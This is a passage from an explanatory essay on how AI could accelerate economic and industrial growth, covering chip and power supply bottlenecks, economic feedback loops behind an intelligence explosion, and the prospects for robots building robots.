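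Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives the best-known reply in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI companies to develop a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a firm like a new employee and uses the same software and reads the same messages as its colleagues. The firm wouldn't have to redesign anything first. He thinks such workers may arrive before firms have finished adapting to weaker systems, in which case the economic effects could come quite suddenly.

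An AI "drop-in worker", which takes over an employee's job without other changes to the firm, resembles the first electric motors, which fitted into the existing factory system and changed little. Firms may get the largest gains only after they reorganise around AI workers that can be copied, run all night and share everything they learn. A new employee, human or AI, also needs permission to see the firm's records and somebody to take responsibility for mistakes.

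But simple replacement saves far more with AI. Driving the machinery made up less than a tenth of a factory's costs, so halving it saved less than 5%. Wages make up more than half of costs across the economy. If a firm spends 60% of its budget on staff and AI halves the cost of their work, the firm saves 30% without reorganising anything.

AI could also remove some of the obstacles that delayed electrification. A dynamo couldn't design a factory, so the country had to wait for people to gain experience. Once one AI system has learned to reorganise an insurance office, a company can run thousands of copies, each starting with everything the first one learned. This would help more with the part of the lag that came from learning than with the part that came from old equipment, because an AI consultant can't make it profitable to scrap a factory that still works.

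New firms could avoid that problem, as many did during electrification. Devine notes that utilities had more success selling power to companies putting up new buildings than to those that already generated their own. A new firm that sells software or legal advice could rely on AI workers from the start, and older competitors would have to adapt or lose customers, but a new manufacturer would first need a factory.

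David and Wright warn against treating any of these parallels as a forecast. They found that computers had spread through American business by the late 1980s about as far as electricity had spread through manufacturing around 1900. They saw this as a reason not to give up on computers yet, but they did not think it could show that a surge like that of the 1920s would follow, because that depended on business and policy decisions nobody had made.

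## How fast can the missing infrastructure be built, and could AI speed up the building?

American factories took four decades to electrify. The supply of AI chips is growing much faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Cunningham and colleagues cite a slightly older estimate of 3.3-fold a year for the total stock. At these rates, the computing power sold each quarter would grow about 16-fold in three years, and the total stock about 36-fold.

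Growth was even faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold, but Epoch AI attributes that to a surge after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. It finds hints of a further slowdown since 2024, though these aren't statistically significant.

### What limits the supply of chips

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, can't keep up with orders. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports shortages on the company's most advanced production lines and in packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. TSMC plans to double its packaging capacity from an estimated 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026).

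If this doubling takes two years, it is much slower than the growth in computing power. At 2.5-fold a year, the total computing power of the chips produced would rise 6.25-fold in that time, so each packaged wafer would have to carry about three times as much computing power as before. Better chip designs could provide some of that increase, and Nvidia and the cloud companies are also turning to other packaging firms.

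More packaging might not be enough either. The chip designer Broadcom is also short of optical components and circuit boards. Such shortages can delay finished chips even when the silicon is ready, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity*.

New chip factories take years to build. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and one in Kumamoto, Japan, in 2022, and both started volume production around the end of 2024. The Arizona project took about a year longer partly because TSMC couldn't find enough skilled workers there.

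### Two years for the building, five or more for the power

The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Across the sites Epoch AI tracks, the time from construction to operation ranges from just over a year to about 3.6 years (GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026)). The grid infrastructure to power a data centre can take 5 to 15 years, according to Mercer's *Why some data centers wait years for electricity* (2026).

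AI companies avoid some of this wait by renting sites that already have power. Three of the developers building for Anthropic are bitcoin-mining companies, which already had large grid connections. But the number of such sites is limited.

Companies can also generate their own electricity with gas turbines, but these are scarce too. GE Vernova, a leading manufacturer, had a backlog of 116 gigawatts in July 2026 and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). For comparison, the world's AI chips together use tens of gigawatts.

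| What companies need | Time in 2026 | What mainly sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment for packaging chips | About 8 months | Suppliers' capacity |
| A large data centre | 1 to 3.6 years | Equipment, skilled labour, permits |
| A chip factory | About 3 years | Specialised machines, skilled labour |
| A new gas turbine | Up to 5 years | Suppliers' capacity and their caution about expanding |
| New grid infrastructure | 5 to 15 years | Permits, planning, equipment |

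Physical processes account for little of the time it takes to build the missing infrastructure. Concrete needs about four weeks to reach its rated strength, and turning a wafer into chips takes a few months. Most of the remaining time goes to queues, negotiations and permits, which people could shorten if they had enough reason to.

AI companies could shorten the wait for turbines by paying manufacturers more. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that a factory that makes turbines or transformers normally has to run for decades to pay for itself, so it is worth building only if AI demand lasts 10 to 30 years. For example, a $1 billion factory that earns $50 million a year would take 20 years to recover its cost. If AI companies paid enough to raise its annual profit to $250 million, it would take four years.

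AI companies could afford to pay more for gas turbines. Investors are lending about $35 billion for Anthropic's newest chips, which use just over a gigawatt, and around $11 billion per gigawatt for the buildings. If a gas plant costs $2.5 billion per gigawatt, doubling its price would add only about 5% to the total cost of chips, buildings and power plant. But outbidding others only moves a company up the queue. The industry gets more turbines only after manufacturers build new factories.

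Permission to build is harder to secure with money. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) describes local opposition as a threat even to projects backed by large technology companies. Developers are responding with more flexible projects and with technologies they once considered too unwieldy. For example, a data centre that agrees to use less power when demand peaks may not have to wait for a new power line.

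Up to half of the data centre capacity planned for 2026 could be late (Patrizio, 2026, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*). This would be less serious than it sounds if the delays don't get longer. Suppose companies plan to add 2.5 times as much capacity each year as the year before, and half of it always arrives a year late. The amount that arrives each year is then 30% below plan. That puts the build-out about five months behind, but annual additions still grow 2.5-fold a year.

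### How revenue turns into better AI

Cunningham and colleagues extend their condition for self-sustaining acceleration to include the economic loop, in which revenue from better AI pays for more chips and data. Y stands for economic output or for one company's revenue, T for training compute and D for data. E is experimental compute, and K is the computing power that runs AI researchers. AI progress keeps accelerating if these three terms add up to more than 1:

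- **Software:** ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) / (1 − ε(Ȧ, A))
- **Buying training compute and data:** ε(Y, C) × [ε(C, T) + ε(C, D)]
- **Buying compute for research:** ε(C, A) × ε(Y, C) × [ε(Ȧ, E) + ε(Ȧ, K)] / (1 − ε(Ȧ, A))

The software term is the earlier condition in a different form. Training compute and data raise capability directly, while research compute raises it by improving algorithms. If better AI earned no extra revenue, ε(Y, C) would be zero and only the software term would remain.

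In the earlier example of a loop that fizzles, ε(Ȧ, A) was 0.4, ε(C, A) was 0.5 and ε(Ȧ, C) was 0.8. The software term is then 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. Suppose that 1% more capability raises revenue by 0.4%, that 1% more training compute and data together raise capability by 0.6%, and that 1% more research compute speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.4%. Buying training compute and data then adds 0.24 and buying research compute adds 0.13, which brings the total to 1.04. Revenue from customers would therefore sustain an acceleration that software alone couldn't. If revenue responded half as strongly, the total would be 0.85, and the acceleration would fade.

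Nobody knows how strongly revenue responds. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

### Why the economic loop is slower

The condition determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. An AI company can train a new model in about three months, so it could train twelve generations of models while waiting three years for a chip factory. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loop out of their calibration partly because they expect it to be slower.

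They also assume that purchases of chips and data rise in proportion to revenue. When suppliers can't expand, some of the extra money raises prices instead of buying more. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes this in chip packaging. Until new capacity opens, the economic loop is weaker than the formula implies.

A single company can grow faster than the chip supply by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* expects Anthropic and OpenAI to keep doing this in 2026. If a company had 10% of the world's AI computing power and quadrupled that amount each year while the world's total grew 2.5-fold, it would have half the total after about three and a half years and all of it after about five. From then on, it could grow only as fast as total production allowed. Epoch AI thinks speeding up total production would require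 dramatic economic changes, because the industry already spends nearly $1 trillion a year.

Larger projects may also take longer to complete. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that companies could once rent the chips they needed but now need new data centres and more chip factories, so each further increase in compute takes longer.

Investors have removed one source of delay by paying before the revenue arrives. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was running below $9 billion. By May 2026, its annual revenue was running above $47 billion. Broadcom and Google guaranteed much of the debt. Lenders charged 8.5% on the $4.5 billion of chip debt without a guarantee and 5.75% on most of the rest, so they saw some risk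 but were still willing to lend. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

Funding could become a bottleneck fairly soon. Investment in computing infrastructure has doubled from 0.7% to 1.4% of American GDP. Four more doublings would bring it to about 22%, which is more than all private investment in the country today. Spending could grow that much only if AI had already made the economy much larger, or if households and other industries gave up a great deal.

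### Explosions driven by software, chip technology and chip production

AI could also improve its own hardware. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes two ways this could happen. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and existing factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and do everything needed to supply them, including mining.

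| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth in effective computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to make enough new chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 10⁵-fold on Earth |

The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate. Software researchers run into diminishing returns, but Davidson and colleagues think progress is about as likely as not to speed up. For chips, each doubling of research effort has historically coincided with about five doublings of computing power per dollar. The argument is even simpler for robots, because twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones, as long as raw materials last.

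Acceleration is more likely when several feedback loops operate together. Davidson and colleagues give a 75% chance of acceleration when software and chip technology both improve, and 90% when chip production does too. These figures leave out regulation and other human obstacles, so the real chances are lower. If software alone isn't enough, an intelligence explosion could still happen, but it would start more slowly. In one of their scenarios, AI progress begins at about the pace of 2020–2024 and becomes extremely fast only after industry has expanded.

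AI is expected to automate software research first, because AI companies can record their own work. Chip research depends more on specialised knowledge that engineers pass on to their apprentices, and testing an idea requires making something physical.

Better chip technology is the most promising way around slow construction, because it gets more computing out of existing factories and power plants. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months, and its power capacity every ten. At those rates, computing per watt has already been rising about 1.4-fold a year.

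The physical limits are far away. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that chips could become about 200 times more energy-efficient with current technology, and perhaps a million times with entirely new designs. It estimates that chip production could also grow, through a 100-fold rise in AI's share of electricity and a 3,000-fold rise in the energy that the whole economy captures, using solar power on Earth. Part of the rise in AI's share has already happened. The paper puts that share at 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, but AI now uses tens of gigawatts, which is around 1%.

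### Robots that build robots

If robots could do all the work in factories and on building sites, they could build more robots, more factories and the power plants to run them. Forethought calls the resulting rapid growth an industrial explosion. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with data on the equipment each industry owns, to estimate how fast this growth could be. Binder assumes that AI can already do all human cognitive work, including controlling robots, but that technology otherwise stays as it was in 2017.

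Physical output could double roughly every year if automated equipment could build more of itself. Today's economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four fifths of what it makes, and because extra factories are useless without workers to run them. Suppose $100 worth of automated equipment can make another $100 worth in a year, after replacing whatever wears out. If the owners reinvest everything, the stock doubles in a year. If they reinvest half, it grows by 50% a year and doubles in about 20 months, the figure Binder gives for that case. Allowing for construction time, the doubling still takes well under two years.

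The start would be slower, because the economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

How long it would take to build a robot workforce depends on how many robots there are at the start. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, but most are arms that repeat a few movements, so the table also includes a start from 50,000 general-purpose robots. The two targets are 170 million robots (about the size of the American labour force) and one billion.

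| Robots at the start | Target | Doublings | Years at 1 year each | Years at 4 years each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 million | 170 million | 5.2 | 5 | 21 |
| 4.7 million | 1 billion | 7.7 | 8 | 31 |
| 50,000 | 170 million | 11.7 | 12 | 47 |
| 50,000 | 1 billion | 14.3 | 14 | 57 |

The stock of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2024. At that rate, it would double every eight years and take 42 years to grow from 4.7 million to 170 million.

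Manufacturers could skip many of the early doublings by converting car factories, as the United States did to build aircraft in 1942. Humanoid robots need similar parts to cars, and the world makes about 90 million vehicles a year. If a tenth of that capacity made robots instead, at one robot per car, it would produce 9 million a year. A stock of 50,000 robots would grow 180-fold in the first year, or more than seven doublings. Reaching a billion would take about seven more, which would be harder to speed up because they would need much more steel, electricity and machinery than the car industry uses.

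The incentive to build robots would be strong. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing labour that costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock. At 40 hours a week, it would take about six months.

### Hands, know-how, mines and neighbours

Robots may not be dexterous enough for this work, however intelligent the AI controlling them. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* compares the roughly 17,000 touch receptors in a human hand with the 17 sensors in one robot hand and the 94 in another. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand, while an advanced five-fingered robot hand could carry only four. Better hands will require new materials and motors, and engineers have to build prototypes to find out whether a sensor survives a month of hard use.

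A reader of the magazine replied that people learn to steer unfamiliar robots within hours, so a superhuman AI should at least be able to do the same. Binder adds that amputees have farmed and welded with simple hooks, and that factories could redesign jobs to not require hands. These are good arguments that robots could move parts around a new factory, but weaker arguments that they could repair old machinery or lay cable in a cramped building, where they have to work with what is already there.

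Factory knowledge is a more serious problem for Binder's estimate. The tables record what a chip factory buys but not what its engineers know, so the calculation assumes a new factory would run as well as the old ones. TSMC had to bring experienced staff from Taiwan to get its Arizona factory working. Once an AI had learned to run one factory, a company could copy it to the next, but the AI would first need access to a working factory and enough time to learn.

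Raw materials look like a smaller obstacle. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even a tenfold rise in its costs would raise overall costs by about 9%. Binder expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold, and thinks switching to solar, batteries and nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years. But a new mine often takes more than ten years to open, with much of that time spent on exploration and permits, so materials could be scarce for a while even if they are cheap in the long run.

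Some work may be impossible to automate. Binder argues that if people still have to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold, or more than four doublings, before it runs short of people. This is more optimistic than Jones's weak-links argument because Binder assumes that former accountants and drivers can learn whatever work is left.

Governments could also forbid the build-out. Binder thinks a ban would be unstable, since any country that allowed robots would soon become much richer than those that didn't. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* says the estimate of roughly annual doubling holds even with heavy regulation. But a country that allows robots still needs chips to run them, and very few companies can make advanced chips or the machines that print them. As long as that is true, a few governments could slow the build-out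 almost everywhere.

### AI managers before robots

People could do much of the physical work until there are enough robots. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill describe AI-directed human labour as the first phase of an industrial explosion. A worker might wear a camera and an earpiece, and an AI would explain each step and check the result.

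There will be plenty of AI managers for construction work. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* cites an estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million copies of a frontier model at once. That would be at least four copies for each of the about 8 million construction workers in the United States.

AI guidance could help most with the shortage of skilled labour. If it let new workers do half of an electrician's tasks, the same electricians could cover twice as many sites. In the customer support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, an AI assistant helped the least experienced workers most. Wiring a building also takes manual skill, but American shipyards in the Second World War were able to use many workers who had never built a ship by dividing skilled jobs into simple ones.

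Faster construction helps only where construction is the bottleneck. If a data centre takes two years to build and its power connection takes five, finishing the building in one year saves no time. AI managers would have to speed up turbine factories and power lines first, and they can't grant permits or make residents want a data centre.

The number of people also limits how far construction can grow. Moving 5% of American workers into construction would roughly double its workforce, and AI could make that easier by taking over office jobs. Three doublings would require more than a third of all workers. AI-directed labour could therefore speed up the first few years of building, when robots are scarcest, but growth could not continue for long without robots. The workers' cameras would also record how they did the job, providing the data robots need to replace them.
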